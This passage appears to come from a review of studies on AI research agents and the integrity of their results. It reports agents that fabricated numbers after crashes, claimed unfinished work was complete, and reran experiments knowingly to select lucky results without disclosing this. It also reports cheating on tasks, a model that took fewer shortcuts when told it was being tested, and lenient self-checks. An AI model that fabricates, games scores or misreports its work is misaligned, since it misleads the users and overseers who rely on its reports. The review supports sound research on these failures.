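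The chain model would suggest otherwise. One possible reason is that the judge checks roughly the same number of criteria however long the run was. Another is that many of the errors enter while the agent writes the paper, which takes a similar number of steps whether the project was short or long. With only 15 papers per agent, a modest effect of length could also have gone undetected.

### Earlier systems

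The best-known figure is older and rests on much less evidence. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark contains 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops, but the figure comes from ten tasks, all run by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 44% and 97%.

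The study still shows how the invalid results arose. They often followed an error the agent had seen, such as a program crash or a missing software package. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent generated plausible-looking numbers and presented them as findings, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases because the values were implausible. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases.

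### Checking papers claim by claim

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, built a tool that checks single results. It gives a coding agent the paper and its code, and the agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, together with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code and any saved logs, looking for contradictions or for enough evidence to confirm the claim.
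3. If reading does not settle the matter, it runs the experiment.
4. It gives one of six verdicts.

FabScore labels each claim as verified, unverifiable or one of three kinds of fabrication. A claim is unverifiable if the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient. The kind of fabrication depends on whether the input data, the experimental procedure or the reported result differs from what the paper describes. If a claim has several faults, the earliest in that order decides the verdict. FabScore counts honest mistakes, such as a wrongly coded formula, as fabrication. In the narrower sense, fabrication means reporting a result that was never produced.

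Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers with 6,978 claims. FabScore verified half of the claims, contradicted 21.2% and could not settle the remaining 28.8%. Four in five of the contradictions concerned the procedure, and in almost half of those, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials that reached the goal, but its evaluation script had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise.

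The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author and some human involvement.

| Source of the papers | Year | Claims contradicted | Claims unverifiable | Papers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
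| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 2026 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers appear much more accurate than the rejected ones, mainly because FabScore could not check two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Of the claims it could check, it contradicted 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. AI Scientist, the oldest system, did fairly well because it started from code templates and fixed datasets, which left fewer chances for error.

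FARS, the newest system, had about five contradicted claims out of 1,352. In one, the paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the agent's own results file recorded 2.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS benefits from more advanced models and from dividing the work among several agents. The systems also differ in their topics and in how much code they supply, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

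When FabScore contradicts a claim, it is nearly always right. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it reported when run with Claude Code. The experts did not search for fabrications it had missed, but Chen and colleagues also ran the process on the same papers with another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. Codex reported 337 fabrications, of which the experts confirmed 270. Because Codex raised more false alarms, the researchers chose Claude Code for the full study. But if the two agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code found only about half of the real mismatches, and the overall rate of 21.2% is too low.

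AI reviewers had already assessed the Agents4Science papers but raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 claims that FabScore contradicted. They did best on false descriptions of the data, where they caught about half, and worst on procedures, where they caught 10.2%. Of the reviews that did catch something, 63% relied on contradictions within the paper's text and only 4% on a mismatch with the code, so a consistent description of an experiment that never took place could go unnoticed.

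### Claims that the work is finished

An agent also reports on its work in its closing message to the user. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific tasks with fixed data and a list of required outputs. The team also built one of the models, Apodex 1.1. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It must outline the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells move, compare two groups statistically, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report.

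A task counts as passed only if the submission meets every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 of 97 tasks (20.6%). Average scores for partial progress were far higher, up to 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9, yet no agent passed any task. Most failed submissions were largely correct, as they were under strict grading in *Into the Unknown*.

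The agents' final messages gave little indication of whether a run had failed. Su and colleagues examined 970 runs that used the Claude Code harness, of which 849 failed. The final message said the work was complete in 641 of the failed runs (75.5%) and in 90.1% of the successful ones. These counts imply that 14.5% of the runs with such wording had succeeded, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

This measure is cruder than an integrity check because it only searches for words. An agent that writes "the report is complete" may have missed one formatting rule without misstating any result. Agents used such wording less often in failed runs that scored below 50 (61.2% of cases), so their messages reflect large failures to some extent.

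Visible errors were also a poor warning of failure. At least one tool returned an error in 94.2% of the successful runs and 80.7% of the failed ones. Agents evidently recover from many of these errors, and a run with no error message can still fail.

### How often human papers contain errors

People also publish inconsistent numbers, and researchers have measured this best for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Anyone can recalculate it from the test statistic printed next to it, and the program statcheck does so automatically. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* used statcheck on articles in major psychology journals. About half of the articles that reported significance tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. About 13% contained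 a gross inconsistency, which may have affected the statistical conclusion. In an average article, 10.6% of the p-values were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent.

Rates differ between fields and journals. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found errors in 63.0% of articles and gross errors in 20.5%, but only 23.8% of articles in the Journal of Applied Psychology had any error. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found errors in 38.7% of philosophy articles that report experiments. For AI research, *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Depending on where the papers appeared, 24% to 36% had at least one potentially substantive mistake.

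About half of those psychology articles would fail by the standard of *Into the Unknown*, because a single inconsistent p-value would be enough. The agents' failure rate was higher, at 84%. On average, the nine agents left about 28% of the integrity criteria unmet, nearly three times the share of inconsistent p-values in an average psychology article. GPT-6 Astra left 2.2% unmet, which is closer to the rate of gross errors.

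These comparisons are rough because the human studies covered only the published text. Statcheck tests whether the numbers in an article agree with one another. It would not detect a value copied from the wrong run, or a script that deleted the wrong documents, if the statistics were calculated correctly from the faulty result. The share of human papers with results that their authors' records do not support must therefore be higher than statcheck's figures for gross errors suggest, by an unknown amount. The weakest six agents, which missed at least a third of the criteria, are probably worse than human authors. Finding out whether Astra is better or worse than people would require the same integrity check on human papers and their complete working files.

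## Are false results invented, mixed up or selected, and does the agent know?

An agent can report a false result without fabricating anything. In misattribution, the number is real but comes from a different run, metric or experiment than the one reported. In selective reporting, the number comes from the right experiment, but the agent presents the best of many attempts without saying so.

The remedy for a false result depends on whether the agent noticed it. An agent that unknowingly copies a number from the wrong file needs better error detection. Better detection would not help an agent that reruns an experiment until chance produces a good score and then leaves out the reruns, because it has already detected the problem and needs to be honest about what it did. The finished papers can look the same in both cases. In the chain model, if an agent detects every error (d = 1) but corrects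 none (r = 0), as many errors survive as if it had detected none.

The best place to look for the difference is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and wrote. The clearest sign that the agent knew a result was wrong or misleading is that it wrote so before the final report. If it didn't, that proves little, since an agent can notice a problem without writing it down. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

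### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments from *Into the Unknown*. The judge marked 469 of the 2,376 integrity criteria as failed, and could also leave a criterion undetermined. Most of the failures came from criteria that compare the paper with the work. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matches the code, 38% of those on tracing numbers to their source, and 26% of those on which work the agent did.

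The judge almost never found overt cheating. The rate was 1% for typed-in results, 1% for using someone else's code, and zero for repeating the published method instead of doing new work. The judge also found little selective reporting (5%).

These verdicts do not show where a wrong number came from, so the researchers used their hand-labelled samples, which contain 256 numbers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right entry in the agent's files. They could not find 6 at all, and found the other 47 only under a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. After weighting, these misattributed numbers accounted for 81% of the unsupported ones.

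In one paper, the error reported for a new method was actually the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. Others reported a single run as an average over three. The six missing numbers are not proof of fabrication either, because some came from earlier literature and the agents appear to have calculated others while writing without saving them.

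However, a number's presence in the files is weak evidence that the agent took it from there, because a working directory contains so many numbers that an invented one would often match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made 1,351 reported numbers wrong by adding seven units in the last decimal place, and about 88% of them still matched an entry in the files. Before weighting, 89% of the unsupported numbers also matched an entry, which is roughly the rate expected if agents had invented them all. For instance, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

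The case for misattribution therefore depends on the kind of entry that matched. The annotators found only a few matches with unrelated lines like this one. More often, the entry was a plausible source for a copying mistake, such as the baseline's score on the same measure. Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them, after the first had revised four labels to follow the written rules.

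The split also covers only numbers, not descriptions of the work. About half of the papers in *Into the Unknown* claimed work the agent had not done. If an agent repeats an experiment nine times and reports ten runs, it has invented a run, even if every number in the paper's tables is real. In the mostly older papers that Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked with FabScore, simulated or typed-in values often replaced part of an experiment. Outright invention may have become rarer as models improved, but the two studies used different tasks and definitions.

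### Four tests of two 2025 systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested experimentally whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, favor misleading results, which counting errors in finished papers cannot show. Both systems are old by current standards; The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen in training. A program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could test for four bad practices separately.

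**Choosing easy benchmarks.** In one test, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 were asked to choose four datasets from a list of 20 that had random names and increasing difficulty. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best earlier scores, compared with 18% when it could not.

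**Training on test data.** The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on test data in 20 runs each. The AI Scientist v2 did exceed the limit in five runs, scoring between 97% and 100% in four of them, but it had used only part of the dataset or made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one of them it logged faster training as the reason, but it didn't mention the change in either paper.

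**Choosing flattering metrics.** To test whether the systems would report only the higher score, the researchers gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that score was lower. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but sometimes replaced them with one of its own.

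**Selecting by test score.** Researchers are supposed to choose their best model using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on all three. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. A sound selection procedure would have made the same choices as before, because it wouldn't use the test scores.

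| System | Best experiment chosen: original scores | Reversed test scores | Worst experiment chosen: original scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment almost half the time when that experiment had the best test score. This bias can arise without any intention to mislead. Both systems pass test scores to an automatic step that picks the most promising experiment, so the fault lies at least partly in how their developers built them. The model that writes the paper may just describe the experiment it receives.

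Luo and colleagues also measured how well an outside checker could find such problems. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects for each practice, half of them affected, and planted some of the faults themselves. It classified 51% of projects correctly from the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The share of affected projects it caught rose from 32% to 67% for selection by test score.

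Even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A newer model would probably do better, but no model can detect discarded runs from a paper that doesn't mention them.

### How much the best of many runs exaggerates

Selection can produce a convincing result from a method that does nothing. Suppose a new training method is exactly as good as the old one, and chance differences between runs follow a normal distribution. The expected value of the best of n runs, in standard deviations above the mean, is

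∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For ten runs, this comes to 1.54. If scores typically vary by one percentage point from run to run, the best of ten will appear to improve on the old method's average by about 1.5 points.

| Runs of the useless method | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best beats a single run of the old method | Chance that at least one run passes a 5% significance test |
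|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 99% |

The third column needs no assumption about the distribution. If the two methods are equally good, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best. Ten of those runs use the new method, so it has a 10 in 11 chance of producing the best result.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose an agent makes ten runs and tests each on four datasets with independent noise of equal size. If it picks the one run with the best average, that average is too high by about 0.77 standard deviations of a single score, because averaging over four datasets halves the noise. If it instead picks the best run for each dataset and averages those scores, the result is too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

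Part of this luck disappears when someone tests the chosen model on new questions. The rest remains because some training runs happen to produce better models than others. But this remaining luck isn't evidence that the method is better, and the next person to use the method should expect an average run.

### Reruns that the agents knew were misleading

Two agents did this in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). In the test, an agent must invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had no internet access.

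Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset. On a generous reading, Sol's submission achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

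The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention them. A better error detector would have made no difference, because both agents went ahead after recognising the problem.

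Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended work), but they also consider confusion and incoherent behaviour possible. The evidence comes from two agents on one task, so it shows that agents sometimes select results knowingly, but not how often they do so.

The agents also did not fully disclose where their ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It searched the code it had received for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of the technique, but did not mention it in the write-up. Yet Astra had by far the best integrity record in *Into the Unknown*. Tracing numbers to their source would not reveal such an omission or a selected result, because the reported numbers come from real runs.

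### What developers and testers report

OpenAI has acknowledged similar behaviour in its system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests of its models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the June card for GPT-5.6, which reported "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that in coding tasks the model went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates remained low.

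Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives OpenAI's explanation that the model is overeager to complete tasks and reads its instructions too permissively, treating shortcuts as allowed unless they are forbidden. This could help explain why Sol did well in *Into the Unknown*, where the agents could read every integrity requirement before they started. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly in long runs.

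METR (2026) tested Sol before its release, under an agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal team the right to approve the published account. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated. Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting the runs with cheating as successes raised the horizon to over 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, so measuring how long a task an agent can complete also depends on recognising false successes.

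Newer models appear to cheat less, but this is hard to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. It also discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes tests on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. At first peralice took some of the flagged runs for grader mistakes, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. peralice then found that the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from those in the model's code, and that the differences changed what the solution did.

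On one task, peralice then added a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 went from taking a shortcut in 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is evidence that it can often tell the shortcut is wrong. If it hadn't noticed, learning about the test should have made little difference, unless the sentence made it more careful in general. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls the findings very tentative.

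### Which explanations have evidence?

Careless record-keeping best explains wrong numbers in papers that otherwise describe real work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues favour this explanation and compare these errors with the mostly inadvertent ones in human papers. The mistakes they found are familiar ones, such as confusing a mean with a standard deviation. The agents also differed widely on the criteria for whether the text matches the code. GPT-6 Astra failed none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16%, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%.

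One could test whether carelessness explains the errors by checking their direction. Careless copying should make an agent's method look worse about as often as better. If most of the errors made the method look better, carelessness could not be the whole explanation, even if no transcript contained an admission.

Agents sometimes make things up to get past an obstacle, which carelessness cannot explain. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents whose download tool did not work could make up the file's contents, save the file and tell the user that the download had succeeded, instead of reporting the failure. In *MLR-Bench*, Claude Code did much the same after program crashes. In both studies, the agent had encountered the failure before inventing anything, so poor detection was not the main problem.

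This and OpenAI's mention of overeagerness both suggest that pressure to finish plays a part. The pressure seems to come from the demand for a result rather than from lack of time. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had no time limit, and a given agent was no less honest in longer runs.

Training could be the source of that pressure. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. If the grader scores a lucky run as highly as a real improvement, training will reward both. The reruns in InnovationEval and Fable 5.2's response to the mention of a benchmark are consistent with this, but neither shows that training was the cause. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores and showed that a selection step that rewards apparent success picks misleading results. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but that step chose between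 finished experiments and did not train a model. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for the score it reports and the other for the score on a fresh rerun, and then compare how often each leaves out its failed attempts.

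## Can an agent find the mistakes in its own work?

Many of the wrong numbers in agents' papers look like unintentional mistakes, which an agent could correct if it found them. In many fields, checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take months of computation, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. If research also worked this way, any agent able to carry out a study could easily check it.

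Some research is much faster to check than to do. In the deduplication study, training takes days, while comparing the score in the abstract with the score in the log takes seconds, and reading fifty of the deleted documents takes minutes. Other checks take as long as the work itself. To learn whether removing duplicates or the extra repetition improved the model, the agent would have to train another model. Missing experiments are also hard to spot, because they leave no trace in the results.

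Checking becomes a bottleneck when agents produce more than people can read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that produced notes, paper drafts, proofs and code within a few weeks. The researchers estimated that they would need months to review it all, and thought they might be unable to judge some of the results. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

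One response is to choose problems whose answers are easy to check. In *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) describes twelve biology problems chosen because a standard laboratory can test each answer within days to weeks. In mathematics, programs such as Lean can check a formal proof, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Torres (2026) reports a gap of this kind in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in *No. 036*.

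### Finding errors and fixing them

Together, two studies from 2023 indicate that language models are worse at finding errors than at fixing them. Huang and colleagues found that models did not improve their reasoning when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix errors when told where the errors were.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who made the error. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the mistake was the answer 3. The model corrected the user at some length, but when the same words appeared in its own reply, it let them stand. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

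blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when the error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error, but in only 28% after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

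These models had the knowledge to fix the errors, since they fixed them for users. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In the usual datasets for models without reasoning training, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

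Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Research agents now run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure does not describe them. The figure also comes from planted errors, and Tsui warns that it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting natural mistakes as someone else's therefore helped only a little, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

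*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) relates the blind spot to how an error spreads through a model's later steps. It cites Li, who treats detecting an error and correcting it as separate abilities, and who found that the chance of a correction does not simply fall the deeper an error lies in the reasoning.

### How agents rate finished work

An agent that has finished a project must judge hundreds of steps together. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model wrote a solution, then a second copy reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could explore the code but not see test results.

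| Model | Tasks solved | Reviewer's average estimate | Successes ranked above failures: ordinary review | Successes ranked above failures: bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The last two columns give the chance that the reviewer rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. A user could correct the inflated averages by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate, but that would not help a reviewer that can barely tell good solutions from bad ones.

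Seeing more of the work did not help the models tell successes from failures. Estimates they made before any coding began were slightly better at this (62%, 53% and 64%), though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

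In the bug hunt, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for flaws before estimating a solution's chance of success, which helped somewhat. For example, one failed solution added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The ordinary reviewer judged this sensible and gave it 85%, while the bug hunter noticed that a later function would still leave the field out and gave it 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for bad solutions more, but with 100 tasks this difference was not statistically significant.

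Research agents can be overconfident even when one comparison would correct them. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve how a learning program reuses past experience. The agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. Each of its optimistic statements came after it had changed code or launched a job, not after a test. When intermediate results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training rather than question the approach.

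A model's internal activity may contain more information about its chances of success than its output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of three small open models to predict whether they would succeed at programming and database tasks. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on the models' output. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the models research agents use.

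### What a weak check lets through

Suppose an agent produces 100 results and 30 are sound, which is close to the success rates in Kaddour and colleagues' test. A check that passes every sound result and 60% of the wrong ones accepts 72 results (30 sound and 42 wrong), so only 42% of the accepted results are sound. If the check passes only 10% of the wrong results, it accepts 37, of which 81% are sound.

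The share of wrong results that a check lets through is its false acceptance rate, F. If a share s of all results is sound and the check passes all of those, the sound share of the accepted results is

s / (s + (1 − s)F)

| False acceptance rate | Accepted results that are sound | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 37% | Ordinary review, Kaddour and colleagues |
| 60% | 42% | The example above |
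| 45% | 49% | Bug hunt, Kaddour and colleagues |
| 39% | 52% | Ten command-line agents checking their own solutions |
| 10% | 81% | The example above |
| 2% | 96% | Hypothetical |

The rows for Kaddour and colleagues assume that a user accepts every solution with an estimate of at least 70%. All rows for real agents are best cases, because those agents would also reject some sound work.

The share of accepted results that are sound depends heavily on how good the work was before the check. If 90 of the 100 results were sound, the check that passes 60% of wrong results would leave 94% of accepted results sound. A weak check can therefore look adequate on easy tasks and fail when the same agent moves to harder ones.

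As with voting, repeating a weak check helps only if the repetitions miss different errors. Five checks that each independently miss 60% of wrong results would together miss about 8%, and 85% of the accepted results would be sound. If all five miss the same errors, only 42% would be sound, the same as with one check. In *Into the Unknown*, most papers still failed the integrity check after repeated rounds of self-review.

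### How research agents check their papers

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read the trajectories of 64 randomly chosen submissions, covering all nine agents. In 58 of them they found what they call lenient self-verification, where the agent either took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Less often, agents left known shortfalls unfixed or cut back the work without permission.

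In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check whether all the experiments had finished. This script took its list of expected experiments from the launch script rather than from the plan. It therefore reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never started.

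The checker compared the completed runs with the scheduled ones and correctly found that every scheduled run had finished. The agent took this to mean that every planned run had finished. In later reviews it kept relying on the checker without comparing it with the plan, so rerunning the checker could not reveal that some planned runs had never been scheduled.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a study of quantum simulation that required results for four test problems on two layouts of a quantum chip. Its script listed all eight combinations but checked only for the four on the second layout. The agent then marked the whole requirement as passed. It had skipped the runs for two of the other four combinations, arguing that the results would be identical to ones it already had.

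Agents also checked what was easy to search for. In another paper, Opus 4.8 searched the text for typesetting errors, placeholders and outdated phrases, and reported that every check had passed. About 300 steps later, it noticed that a table listed 17 features for a method that the paper said had 27. Claude Opus 5 found that its bibliography was too short, which its script had missed because it tested whether each citation led to an entry, not whether there were enough entries. Such errors are minor, but Fable 5 also wrote that certain quantities agreed "to within a few percent" between runs, while the excerpts that Lee and colleagues published show about 53 for one run and 2.6 for another.

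The trajectories also contain successful self-checks. Opus 4.8 found and corrected a wrong constant in the quantum study's reference calculation. It noted that two earlier tests could not have caught this kind of error, since a simulation with the wrong constant can still converge and conserve energy. In the paper with the incomplete table, it read the finished text from start to end and found nine substantive errors that its searches had missed. Opus 5 built a test of its explanation for a result and rewrote the abstract when the test did not support it, but Lee and colleagues judged that the new conclusion still went too far.

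These cases show that the agents could find serious errors when they compared the work with something new. The figure of 58 in 64 counts runs with at least one lenient check, and a run can contain thousands of steps, so it does not measure how often the agents found such errors. Every submission in the benchmark had also failed some requirement, so a stricter check would have found something in every run the readers examined.

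### Reviewers that read and reviewers that run the code

A much larger study shows what happens when agents also check one another. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint of 19 November 2026 by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, followed 936 agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The agents worked for 35 human laboratories and wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly about small language models. Their operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

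Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly withdrew or amended a claim before the study came out. They made 32 corrections, often within hours. The study does not report how many errors went uncorrected, so these figures do not give a detection rate. The agents may have been more willing to admit mistakes because negative results earned the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

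In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees that read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but according to the journal's AI editor, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

These referees would be almost useless as a filter. If 30 of 100 papers were sound and the journal accepted only the papers that drew no objection, it would accept about 11 sound papers and 22 flawed ones, raising the sound share from 30% to 34%. The sample is small, however. Stronger models might also do better, since the journal paid only $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or about four cents each.

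Reading the code worked much better. When the journal ran out of credit for its referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in all three. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and another script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent inspected its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

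Running the code could also show which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those they called minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%). A referee who only reads a paper can therefore suggest useful tests, but the major and minor labels only partly predict which criticisms will overturn the conclusion.

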